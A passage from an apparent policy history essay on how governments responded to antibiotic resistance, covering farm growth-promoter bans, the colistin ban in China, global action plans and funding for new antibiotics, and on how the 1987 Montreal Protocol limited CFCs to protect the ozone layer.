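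The committee estimated that British animals received about 168 tonnes of antibiotics in 1967. In 2016, farm animals and pets received about 337 tonnes. The comparison is rough because neither figure allows for changes in the number of animals, but it suggests that the policy did not succeed. After 1969, the government set up an advisory body on antibiotics but gave it no money or powers, and dropped a plan to test meat for resistant bacteria.

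The permitted growth promoters were also less safe than the committee had supposed. Avoparcin had no medical use, but it is chemically similar to vancomycin, which hospitals rely on for infections that resist other treatment. *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock* describes how avoparcin in poultry feed led to gut bacteria called enterococci that vancomycin could not kill. It is also difficult to reserve some antibiotics for people by giving animals different ones, because plasmids can carry resistance to several drugs at once.

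### Bans that went further

Sweden banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. Although practically all Swedish feed for pigs and broiler chickens contained them at the time, the national farmers' federation had asked for the ban in 1984, after a long debate in the media, according to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*. *Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks* says that governments took nearly two decades after the Swann report to take concrete action. This is true of complete bans, but it overlooks the ban of 1971.

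Farmers can have a financial reason to request a ban on antibiotics in feed, even when using them is profitable. A ban on everyone costs each farmer far less than stopping alone, because his competitors lose the same advantage and prices can adjust. He also gains if customers dislike the practice, as Swedish consumers seem to have done. Imports can still undercut him, which may help to explain why national bans became harder to keep within a common market. When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it had to produce scientific evidence to keep its ban.

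Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995 and virginiamycin in 1998, and its farmers gave up the remaining growth promoters by the end of the decade. Danish monitoring found that resistance to vancomycin-type antibiotics in *Enterococcus faecium* from broilers fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 6 per cent in 2000. In pigs it stayed near 20 per cent until farmers also cut their use of an unrelated antibiotic, tylosin, and then fell to 6 per cent. The genes for resistance to the two kinds of drug were linked, so tylosin use had been preserving both. Total antibiotic use in Danish livestock fell from about 206 tonnes in 1994 to 94 tonnes in 2001, although vets prescribed more for young pigs. According to *Nonmedical Uses of Antibiotics*, a 2002 World Health Organization report found that ending the use of growth promoters had only a small effect on pig production and none on poultry production.

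Denmark probably did better than Britain because it also limited what vets could earn from selling drugs, and because it measured resistance from the start. Without those measurements, nobody would have known why the avoparcin ban was failing in pigs.

The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997 and four more growth promoters in 1998. It ended the practice altogether in 2006, 37 years after Swann. British farms later greatly reduced their total antibiotic use as well. EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026) reports that sales in 2025 were 15.9 milligrams per kilogram of livestock, less than half the 2014 level. Even so, the share of sampled *E. coli* that resisted several drugs rose to 29 per cent in the latest results. One year's rise may not mean much, but resistance evidently does not always fall when use does. The problem of prescriptions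 also remains. EU law no longer allows farms to use antibiotics to make up for poor hygiene or inadequate husbandry, but Nunan (2026), in *Is Europe losing its focus on reducing farm antibiotic use?*, sees little evidence that countries apply this rule properly.

The United States took longest to act. An FDA task force examined the danger in 1972, and in 1977 the agency proposed to withdraw penicillin and most tetracycline growth promoters. Farm and drug companies objected that nobody had shown harm to people, and Congress told the agency to wait for more research. In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences reported that the hazard had been neither proved nor disproved, and warned against treating a lack of data as proof of safety. Waiting was unlikely to settle the question, because a decisive study would have had to trace bacteria from particular feeds through animals and meat to patients.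 The FDA formally dropped its proposals in 2011.

It then asked manufacturers to give up growth promotion voluntarily, and by January 2017 they had removed it from the labels of all medically important antibiotics. Sales of these drugs for American livestock fell by about a third that year. Preventive use remained legal under a vet's supervision, so the reform had the same weakness as Swann's. A 2018 California law also put farm antibiotics under veterinary control, but *AI Alone Won’t Solve the Problem of Antibiotic Resistance*, an opinion article in Undark by an infectious disease doctor, says research found little change there.

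### Colistin: from discovery to ban in seventeen months

Colistin is an old antibiotic that doctors use as a last resort against certain bacteria, including some that resist carbapenems, another reserve class of drugs. Farmers in China also fed it to livestock to promote growth. In November 2015 researchers there reported that they had found a gene for colistin resistance, *mcr-1*, in bacteria from pigs, meat and hospital patients. The gene sits on a plasmid, a piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Before then, specialists had known only of colistin resistance carried on the chromosome, which bacteria do not readily share.

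The Chinese agriculture ministry announced in November 2016 that it would withdraw colistin as a growth promoter, and the ban took effect at the end of April 2017. Vets could still use the drug for treatment. Several research groups then measured what happened to the gene:

| Where researchers looked | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Pig farms in several provinces | 81% | 23% |
| Pork | 52% | 29% |
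| Soil and water around slaughterhouses | 49% | 27% |
| Patients in 24 large cities | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |

The farm, pork and environmental figures come from *Antimicrobial resistance interventions in the animal sector*, a review that rates the underlying study as medium quality. The patient figures come from *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae* and count people who carried the bacteria, most of whom may not have been ill. That paper also cites one large pig farm where prevalence of the mcr-1 gene fell from 86.4 to 5.6 per cent.

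The colistin resistance gene declined less in Chinese poultry. *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector* pooled published results and found the gene in just under a fifth of *E. coli* samples before the ban and about an eighth afterwards. The gene also persisted in people. *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* found that carriage dropped immediately when the ban began but was still higher in 2019 than in 2011–2013. The study suggests this may be because China approved colistin for human patients in January 2017.

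Carriage in China might have fallen for some reason other than the ban. *Occurrence of mcr-1 and mcr-2 colistin resistance genes in porcine Escherichia coli* found a drop in Germany and other European countries too, from 10.4 per cent of pig samples in 2010–2017 to 2.4 per cent in 2018–2020. But European farms were also cutting their use of colistin in those years, so this drop does not show that carriage in China would have fallen without the ban. The ban is the most likely explanation because of the timing in China and because the gene became rarer in animals, meat and people together.

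The speed of the decision is harder to explain. The danger looked imminent, since a last-resort drug was at stake and the gene had already reached hospitals, but every other government had the same warning. According to the World Organisation for Animal Health's *Annual Report on Antimicrobial Agents Intended for Use in Animals* (2025), eight countries still reported using colistin as a growth promoter in the 2023–24 survey. Losing colistin to resistance would also have done little immediate harm to patients in China, because doctors there did not yet have approval to use it when the Chinese ministry announced its ban.

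Central authority presumably helped, because a ministry that can withdraw a drug by notice avoids the kind of bargaining that delayed British policy between 1965 and 1969. But Brazil and India, both democracies, banned colistin as a growth promoter within four years of the discovery.

The low cost of giving up the drug is probably more important. Chinese farmers could switch to other growth promoters, which stayed legal until 2020. British farmers could also switch in 1971, because the Swann committee had checked that substitutes were available before it recommended a ban. But American farmers also had substitutes in 1977, and Congress stopped the FDA anyway. A low cost to farmers seems to make a fast ban possible only where opponents cannot easily block it. The discovery of *mcr-1* explains why China acted in 2016 and not ten years earlier.

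### How much the world's farms use now

WOAH estimates that farmers and vets worldwide used between 70,600 and 74,000 tonnes of antimicrobials in animals in 2022, based on reports from 107 countries and territories. Among the 85 that reported every year from 2020, use fell by 5 per cent, from 102 to 97 milligrams per kilogram of livestock. A summary by WOAH (2025) gives 107.9 milligrams for 2021, which suggests that use rose before it fell.

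The data cover only three years and are still fragile. WOAH previously reported a 179 per cent increase in Africa, largely because of faulty record-keeping, and has since revised the figure to 52 per cent for 2019 to 2022. The newer figures for 2020 to 2022 show a 20 per cent fall there.

In the same survey, 22 per cent of participants still reported using growth promoters. In *Stop using antibiotics to fatten livestock*, WOAH's director general, Soubeyran (2026), puts the current share at one member in five and says these countries use nearly 50 per cent more antibiotics than those that have stopped. Part of that difference may reflect poorer veterinary care or more crowded farms. Soubeyran points to Thailand, where antibiotic use in livestock more than halved between 2017 and 2019 while the government was placing feed mills under veterinary supervision. On present trends, however, world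 use could rise by almost a third by 2040.

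## Antibiotic resistance worldwide: plans, money and missing drugs

Resistant bacteria cross borders in travellers, patients and food, so a country that restricts its antibiotic use shares the benefit with others and still faces resistance that develops abroad. Free riding is therefore a plausible reason for governments to neglect the problem, which it is not for asbestos. Even so, no one made a prominent case for governments to act jointly until thirty-five years after Fleming's Nobel lecture.

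### From a scientists' statement to a world plan

In January 1981 Stuart Levy, a doctor and microbiologist at Tufts University, held a conference on plasmids in Santo Domingo, where 147 scientists from 27 countries signed a statement on the worldwide misuse of antibiotics. They objected to sales without a prescription, to antibiotic growth promoters, and to companies that marketed the same drug differently in different countries. In *An Awkward Fit*, Kirchhelle and Podolsky (2022) date the first sustained calls for international action to the 1980s and note that these calls came from outside the international organisations.

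Levy later founded an alliance that pressed for common rules on selling and labelling antibiotics. Newspapers covered the statement, but the American and British governments did little. Between 1985 and 1988, the main US federal centre for infectious diseases lost 15 per cent of its staff.

Reformers had more success once they linked resistance to a more popular subject, new infections. Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how bacteria exchange genes, became concerned about new infections during the AIDS epidemic. He persuaded the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, to study them. Its 1992 report, *Emerging Infections*, was mostly about viruses, but it also recommended monitoring resistant bacteria, teaching doctors and farmers to use antibiotics sensibly, and spending public money on new drugs where necessary. Other official reports followed, and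 in 1994 *Newsweek* ran a story on the end of antibiotics.

The WHO, which had held back from a coordinating role since its inconclusive meeting of 1959, launched a global strategy on resistance on 11 September 2001, the day of the terrorist attacks on the United States. Kirchhelle and Podolsky call the attempt ill-fated. In 2013 Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, called resistance a "ticking time bomb", arguably as important as climate change, and asked for it to be added to the national risk register. Two years later the WHO's member states adopted a Global Action Plan, under which each country was to write its own plan. The UN General Assembly endorsed the global plan in 2016, at only the fourth high-level meeting it had held on a health problem.

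None of these documents obliged a government to do anything. Kirchhelle and Podolsky report that at least 248 international reports have dealt with resistance since 1945, and that none has led to a binding international agreement on antibiotic use. The European bans on growth promoters are binding, but they apply only to animals in one region.

### How many people resistance kills

For most of this period nobody had a good estimate of the harm. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* estimated that bacterial resistance caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and was associated with about 4.95 million. People often confuse the two figures.

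Suppose 30 patients die of blood infections that resist the usual drug. If 20 of them would have died even with a drug that worked, resistance caused ten deaths. All 30 deaths are associated with resistance, because a resistant infection killed each patient. The larger number is useful for planning, since a government could prevent all 30 deaths by preventing the infections.

A second *Lancet* study, in 2024, estimated that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and was associated with 4.71 million, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The study forecast that resistance would directly kill more than 39 million people between 2025 and 2050, an average of about 1.5 million a year. This was far below the figure that politicians had been hearing since 2014.

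The earlier number came from a review that the British government commissioned from the economist Jim O'Neill. He warned that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world economy a cumulative $100 trillion. The research institute RAND Europe and the accountancy firm KPMG had each modelled what would happen if resistance increased in three common bacteria and in HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The 10 million figure came from a KPMG scenario in which resistance rose sharply and the number of infections doubled.

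These two assumptions multiply each other. If 10 million people a year catch an infection, 20 per cent of the infections are resistant, and resistance kills a tenth of the patients who have them, it causes 200,000 deaths. If the number of infections doubles and the resistant share rises to 60 per cent, it causes 1.2 million. The death toll is six times as high, although the infection has become no more dangerous to an individual patient. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

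In 2016 the epidemiologist Marlieke de Kraker and two colleagues criticised the O'Neill review's estimate. The bacterial data came largely from European records of bloodstream infections, which the modellers had extrapolated to countries with hardly any records. The review also gave no range of uncertainty, and readers mistook a scenario for a forecast. O'Neill's team had some defence, because the estimate left out many other bacteria and the patients who would miss operations or chemotherapy if antibiotics stopped working. Those omissions lowered the estimate, but they do not make the assumptions that raised it more likely to be true.

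| Year | Caused by resistance | Associated with resistance | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | 700,000 | – | O'Neill review, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria |
| 2019 | 1.27 million | 4.95 million | *Lancet*, 2022, bacteria only |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million | *Lancet*, 2024, bacteria only |
| 2050 | 1.91 million | 8.22 million | *Lancet*, 2024, forecast |
| 2050 | 10 million | – | O'Neill review, scenario |

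The review's numbers were still in use in 2023. NHS England's guide for drug companies, *Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model*, gave the current annual death toll as 700,000 and the predicted toll for 2050 as 10 million if nobody acts. The better estimate for 2019 had by then been in print for over a year.

### What governments promised and what they did

At a second UN meeting in 2024, governments pledged to reduce deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 per cent by 2030. Measured from 2019, this means about half a million fewer deaths a year. The target is easier to meet than it looks because the estimate for 2021 was already about 5 per cent below the one for 2019, although the estimates come from different studies and pandemic restrictions may have temporarily suppressed other infections. Meeting the target would also not show that resistance had fallen, since a government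 can reduce associated deaths with clean water and vaccines while the resistant share of infections stays the same. Clean water and vaccines may well be the best policy for a poor country, but they do not keep antibiotics effective for long unless people also use fewer of them.

Since the 2015 plan, most countries have written national plans, but far fewer report having fully funded and implemented them. Global Issues' *‘An unfulfilled plan helps no one’* (2026) reports on a WHO survey that 183 countries completed. Of these, 173 now have national plans, compared with 79 countries in 2017. Only 22 per cent reported both the necessary funding and full implementation. Some 63 per cent had guidelines on how to use antimicrobials, and just over half had systems to track antibiotic use and resistance. Only 36 per cent had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and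 fungi, and the target for testing capacity is 80 per cent by 2030.

Governments assess themselves in this survey, so even 22 per cent may be too high. A draft agreement for a ministerial conference in Abuja, Nigeria, put the share of adequately financed plans at only about 10 per cent, according to *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026). The UN bodies meant to lead the effort are also having their budgets cut.

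Many plans would be hard to enforce even if they were funded. Poirier (2026) argues in *The need for measurable targets in national action plans on antimicrobial resistance* that without measurable targets nobody can track progress or hold a government to account. This seems right, but the British record suggests that targets and money together may not be enough.

Britain has written three five-year plans and spent over £560 million on its programme between 2020–21 and 2023–24. *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the Committee of Public Accounts, found some progress, particularly in animals, but very little in reducing resistant infections in people, despite ambitious targets. The government then set less ambitious ones for 2024–29. The committee listed obstacles that fall almost entirely outside prescribing policy, including too little use of diagnostic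 tests, badly managed wastewater, gaps in the workforce, and hospital buildings in such poor condition that staff struggle to clean them.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) describes resistance as still worsening. According to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026), the government reported in December 2026 that its current plan was not yet having the expected effect, though prescribing had improved. Resistance might have risen faster without the programme, so the money was not necessarily wasted, but the result is discouraging for one of the countries that have campaigned hardest on the subject.

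In the 2024 declaration, governments also asked for a revised global plan by 2026 and an independent body to assess the evidence. Four international organisations launched that body, the Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance, at the Abuja conference on 7 December 2026. According to allAfrica, it will have 30 experts, who must disclose conflicts of interest and will serve as individuals rather than for their governments. Its secretariat will be in Nairobi, and the organisers hope to hold the first full meeting in 2027.

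The panel could help a health ministry with little money choose between laboratories, sewers and drugs, because the evidence on their relative value is thin. It cannot do much about unfunded plans. Tedros Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, said during the conference that the challenge was "no longer simply to recognise" the threat, as allAfrica reported. In *AMR*, Adebowale-Tambe (2026) describes the compact that ministers in Abuja were considering, which includes commitments on domestic financing and accountability. Like its predecessors, the compact relies on governments to find the money themselves.

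### Why a good antibiotic loses money

In the 1950s, a steady supply of new antibiotics made restraint seem unnecessary, but that supply has since dwindled. NHS England notes that nobody has discovered a new class of antibiotics since the 1980s. Daptomycin, the first drug in its class, went on sale in 2003 but was also discovered in the 1980s. The supply dwindled partly because chemists found the easier drugs first, and partly because the restraint that specialists recommend limits sales of new antibiotics.

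Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve if it kills bacteria that resist all other drugs, because every use favours bacteria that can survive it. The drug therefore sells very little in its first years. Doctors may start using it widely only when resistance to the older drugs has spread, which can take a decade or more. By then the patent may have expired, and other companies can sell cheap copies. So an antibiotic is a worse investment when it is good enough to keep in reserve and doctors use it responsibly.

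Suppose a company needs £30 million a year for ten years to recover its research costs and keep the drug in production. With 100,000 patients a year, a price of £300 per course would be enough. If hospitals save the drug for the 2,000 patients who have no alternative, the same price brings in £600,000 a year. The company would have to charge £15,000 per course, and few health services will pay that when older antibiotics cost a few pounds. A company that makes a new drug for high blood pressure doesn't have this problem, because patients take it every day and nobody tries to limit its use.

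NHS England says that many large companies have scaled back their antibiotic research and that small ones find it hard to raise money. Small companies can fail even after their drugs are approved. Achaogen, a Californian company, won American approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

Manufacturers in the 1950s avoided this problem because doctors did not hold their drugs back. Heavy use made existing antibiotics less effective, but the sales paid for new ones. A government that successfully restricts use, as Barber wanted, also removes the income that funds new drugs, so it has to replace that income.

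### Paying for a drug that stays on the shelf

Governments can subsidise research in advance or reward a company after it succeeds. Rewards are harder to design, because paying companies according to sales encourages overuse. Britain pays a fixed annual fee for access to an antibiotic, however much of it hospitals use, so the company loses no income when a doctor chooses an older drug.

Britain was the first country to test such a scheme. Its 2022 pilot covered two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* describes a later proposal to double the maximum fee from £10 million to £20 million a year for drugs that offer particularly good value.

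Under the permanent scheme, a panel of clinical experts scores each drug by its value to the health service and puts it in one of four payment bands. To qualify, a drug must work against bacteria on the WHO's priority list, and the company must guarantee supply, meet environmental standards in its factories and stop paying its sales staff according to how much they sell. Contracts run for three years at first. The health service can extend them to as long as fifteen years, though it does not intend to go beyond the life of the patent. It can also move a drug to a different band if the drug's value changes, or end the contract. These powers protect taxpayers but make the income less certain for an investor who must decide whether to fund a drug ten years before it exists.

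The scheme has been slow to start. In its 2023 guide, NHS England expected to take six to eight months from advertising the contracts to signing them. It invited bids in August 2024, and its tender notice gave a starting date of 1 April 2026. In June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that awards were likely in November and that contracts would begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026). Marshall also reports a start in 2027. On that timetable, the procurement will have taken more than two years, even though the government had already run a successful pilot and faced no organised opposition.

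Even on schedule, Britain could not fix the market alone. Twenty million pounds a year for ten years is £200 million, well short of the £300 million the company in the example above needs, and real development often costs more. A new antibiotic would benefit patients everywhere, including those in countries that paid nothing towards it, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Free riding explains inaction much better here than it did for prescribing rules, where much of the benefit goes to a country's own patients.

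The United States has by far the largest drug market, so its decision matters most. The PASTEUR Act would create federal subscription contracts worth between $750 million and $3 billion per drug. Members of Congress from both parties introduced it in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but none of those versions became law. A more modest bill, the Stop Superbugs Act, would authorise the National Institutes of Health to help with clinical trials, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. That would make it cheaper to get an antibiotic approved, but a company can still go bankrupt after approval, as Achaogen did.

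The European Union adopted a reform of its drug laws on 25 November 2026. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) calls it an important step and asks Germany to put the reform's subscription model into practice. The model is voluntary, so each member state can still wait for others to pay.

### Did attention follow the harm?

Scott Podolsky, the medical historian who wrote *An Awkward Fit* with Kirchhelle, has traced the response to antibiotic resistance since 1945 and found no direct proportion between the attention it received and the harm it did. If imminence drove action, the two should have risen and fallen together. In the 1950s resistant staphylococci were killing hospital patients around the world, and governments barely reacted. In recent years attention and funding have grown much faster than the burden of resistance. Podolsky gives much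 of the credit to reformers such as Levy and Lederberg, and to the larger concerns that they and their successors linked to resistance, first emerging infections and later economic growth and development.

The finding is weaker because hardly anyone measured the burden of resistance, as Podolsky partly concedes. Officials could respond only to the harm they could see, and in the 1990s they did so to some extent. Reports of drug-resistant tuberculosis and of hospital infections resistant to methicillin or vancomycin helped put the subject on the agenda in the United States and Europe. The record is strong evidence that deaths alone do not produce a response, but weaker evidence against the idea that governments act when they believe a danger is close.

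But the most influential warnings were about a distant danger. O'Neill's projected 10 million deaths were more than thirty years away, and Davies compared resistance to climate change, the standard example of a slow danger. The General Assembly held its 2016 meeting four months after O'Neill's final report, but campaigners had been working towards such a meeting for years, so the report may have had little to do with the date. Still, finance ministers seem to have taken a doubtful projection for 2050 more seriously than the deaths already occurring, perhaps because the projection included a cost in dollars.

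The new ways of framing antibiotic resistance mostly brought it attention. A speech or a national plan costs a government little, so a skilled campaigner can obtain one even when nobody feels much urgency. Reformers have achieved far less on laboratories, sewers and subscription fees for antibiotics, which have to compete with other spending every year. If the imminence of a risk matters, it may matter mainly in these spending decisions.

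Antibiotic resistance is imminent in the sense that it is already causing serious harm. Yet the British government classifies it as a chronic risk, and the Committee of Public Accounts warns that the country would struggle to scale up its efforts if resistant infections caused an epidemic. Because the million deaths a year occur steadily, ministers have no particular day on which to act. The deaths are also hard to see, because families usually hear that a relative died of pneumonia or after an operation, and rarely that a drug failed. Governments may be responding to whether a harm is sudden and visible rather than whether it is imminent, although these often coincide.

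### Why resistance fits health treaties badly

Kirchhelle and Podolsky offer another explanation for the lack of a binding agreement. International health law grew out of fourteen conferences that began in the nineteenth century, mainly because of cholera and plague. The rules assumed a known disease arriving from abroad. A government would report its cases, and other governments would protect themselves with quarantine or similar measures. The regulations of 1951 covered six diseases, and those that replaced them in 1969 soon covered only three. A revision in 2005 greatly widened the range of emergencies, but governments still designed it around events that can be detected and contained.

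Health officials can rarely stop resistance by isolating cases, because billions of harmless bacteria in healthy people and animals also carry the genes. Containing one dangerous strain doesn't remove the selection pressure that produced it. Reducing that pressure requires people to use fewer antibiotics, and nobody knows how large a reduction would stop resistance from rising, let alone reverse it. Resistance has sometimes fallen locally after a drug was restricted, then quickly returned when doctors or farmers started using the drug again.

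It is also unclear who should give something up. Patients today would have to accept some risk so that future patients have drugs that work. Rich countries have used antibiotics heavily since the 1940s, while many poor countries still cannot provide them to everyone who needs them. Kirchhelle and Podolsky contrast this with environmental problems such as ozone depletion, where negotiators had a clearer target and a technical remedy, and it was clearer who had to give up what.

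This is a convincing account of why governments cannot simply add resistance to the existing health regulations, or to the pandemic treaty some reformers had in mind after COVID-19. It explains less about the well-defined parts of the problem. Growth promoters, for example, are specific products with a known use. Several countries have banned them at modest cost, and a treaty could do the same without settling how many antibiotics the world needs. Farming interests and low priority probably explain the lack of such a treaty better than the biology of plasmids does.

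Antibiotic use is harder to limit in human medicine, because a cap on the total would harm populations in which people already die for lack of ordinary antibiotics. Kirchhelle and Podolsky would rather reduce the need for the drugs by investing in sanitation, health care and food production. They criticise international funders for preferring new drugs and diagnostic tests, whose results are easier to count. Clean water saves lives whether or not the forecasts of resistance are right, but their approach costs far more than writing a plan, and they admit that raising the money will be difficult.

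## The ozone layer: treaty limits thirteen years after the first warning

The ozone layer, which Kirchhelle and Podolsky contrast with antibiotic resistance, is the usual example of governments acting in time. Two chemists published the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which obliged them to cut CFCs, although nobody had yet shown that these chemicals had injured anyone. Many accounts credit the Antarctic discovery with the treaty, so the case may not show that governments will accept binding limits before a danger seems close.

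### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. If compressed to ground-level pressure, all the ozone overhead would form a layer only about three millimetres thick.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that companies began making in the 1930s for refrigerators, and later for spray cans, foams and cleaning electronics. They do not burn, corrode or poison anyone. The same stability lets them survive in the lower atmosphere and drift upwards for years, until strong ultraviolet light in the stratosphere breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts in two steps:

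Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from the ozone, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and is left unchanged. It can repeat this thousands of times before ending up in an inactive compound. The damage is much worse over Antarctica, because winter winds trap air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine back into active forms, which destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring.

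Some CFCs last more than a century, so early limits are worth far more than late ones. Suppose the atmosphere holds 20 million tonnes of a gas, factories release another million tonnes a year, and 1 per cent of the stock breaks down annually. Only 200,000 tonnes disappear in the first year, so the stock grows by 800,000. Halving emissions still leaves it growing by 300,000 tonnes, and it takes an 80 per cent cut to stop the growth. If the world waits ten years and then ends all emissions overnight, the stock will have reached about 27.6 million tonnes, and it will need another 32 years just to fall back to 20 million. (The quantities are invented.)

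### From hypothesis to treaty

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the effects of NASA's rockets, worked out that chlorine could destroy stratospheric ozone in a chain reaction. They knew of hardly any chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a large source. Benedick, the treaty's chief US negotiator, told the Senate that neither pair had set out to find fault with CFCs (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005).

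The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), press coverage soon led Americans to cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. The ban caused little disruption because other propellants were available and many customers had already stopped buying sprays, but it did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents.

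Progress then stalled, and forecasts of ozone loss changed every time modellers refined them. A timeline in *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances* shows that the United States under Ronald Reagan at first rejected a control plan from Canada and the Nordic countries, but later joined them in what became the Toronto Group. The group wanted a worldwide aerosol ban, which its members largely had already. The European Community, whose factories had plenty of unused capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments only to research, monitoring and cooperation.

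In May 1985 British scientists published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica showing that spring ozone there was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such an implausible result, and Benedick adds that computers processing American and Japanese satellite data had been rejecting similar readings as errors.

Talks on actual limits began in late 1986. The United States proposed a 95 per cent cut, while the Europeans, led by France, Italy and Britain, wanted a freeze. The treaty of September 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

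It is hard to date when specialists agreed on the risk. A reasonable choice is 1986, because by then about 150 scientists from several countries had produced a joint assessment of the stratosphere, and most accepted the basic mechanism. Proof that CFCs were already destroying ozone came only in March 1988, six months after the treaty. The political delay was therefore about a year if counted from 1986, and there was none if counted from the proof.

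### Did the ozone hole cause the agreement?

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger believable without being that danger. Many writers describe the ozone hole as the warning shot that ended a decade of industry resistance. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the hole's discovery pushed governments towards the Montreal Protocol, and ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, gives a similar account.

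Benedick, however, recalls that during the talks most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The few readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had gone down. At existing emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years. He concludes that the treaty was preventive and rested on theory, and *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* also states that the proof was not conclusive at the time.

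Benedick took part in the negotiations, though he also had some reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight. His account establishes what evidence the negotiators could rely on, but not why ministers and company directors became more willing to settle.

The order of events suggests that the discovery of the ozone hole was not the origin of the treaty. The United States had banned most aerosols seven years earlier. It had also joined the Toronto Group before the discovery, and governments had already signed the Vienna Convention. The discovery did not quickly persuade the main opponents either, as the European Community still wanted only a freeze more than a year later.

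The Vienna Convention contained no limits, but the Montreal Protocol, thirty months later, did. The Antarctic ozone hole may have contributed to that change, as may the joint scientific assessment, progress on substitutes, and a favourable economic study inside the Reagan administration. The record does not show how much each mattered. The hole probably had some effect, since ministers who had read that 40 per cent of the spring ozone over Antarctica had gone would not have ignored it just because its cause was uncertain.

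An expedition was measuring gases over Antarctica while diplomats finished negotiating the treaty in Montreal. About two weeks after the signing, the expedition reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons had caused the ozone hole, and that ozone had also thinned slightly over the populated northern hemisphere. Benedick says that governments then moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

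Scientists had also found a threshold. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, and then the spring ozone collapsed. By 1988 the level was 3 and rising, so stabilising it would have made the hole permanent, and a 50 per cent cut was plainly not enough. The hole therefore explains the phase-out much better than the original treaty, which governments would probably have signed anyway, perhaps later or with weaker limits.

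The ozone treaty does not quite prove that governments will act against remote dangers. Because the gas takes decades to clear, a loss forecast for twenty years' time was already imminent in the sense that waiting would have left too little time to prevent it. But few of the people involved seem to have seen it that way. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

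### Why the limits were affordable

A handful of large companies made most of the world's CFCs, including DuPont in the United States, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. Governments could therefore limit production at the factories instead of supervising millions of users, as they would have to with antibiotics. But such a small group of companies could also organise easily. Executives often sat on official European delegations, and the American negotiators once came across a European Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

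DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, then spent years opposing regulation. In 1986 it supported international limits. Sunstein cautiously attributes the wider shift in American industry that year to significant progress on safe substitutes. Congress was also threatening to impose domestic cuts on American companies whatever other countries did. A treaty would at least bind their European competitors, much as a national ban protected Swedish farmers who wanted to give up growth promoters. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so a company that had invested in them needed a law to create the market.

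DuPont announced a complete phase-out in March 1988, within days of the panel's report. Its 1975 promise is an early example of a trigger commitment, a promise to take a stated measure once a stated sign of danger appears. The promise had no effect for thirteen years, partly because DuPont itself judged what counted as reputable evidence.

Inside the Reagan administration, the budget office opposed strict controls and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the argument by finding that controls would cost far less, and bring far greater benefits, than officials had expected. The EPA's own analysis, published in 1988, came to a similar conclusion for the United States:

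| Billions of 1985 dollars | With the treaty | If the United States acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit of controlling CFCs came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected that without controls there would be over five million skin cancer deaths and more than 25 million cases of cataract by 2165. A 50 per cent cut in CFCs would reduce these to 200,000 deaths and two million cases.

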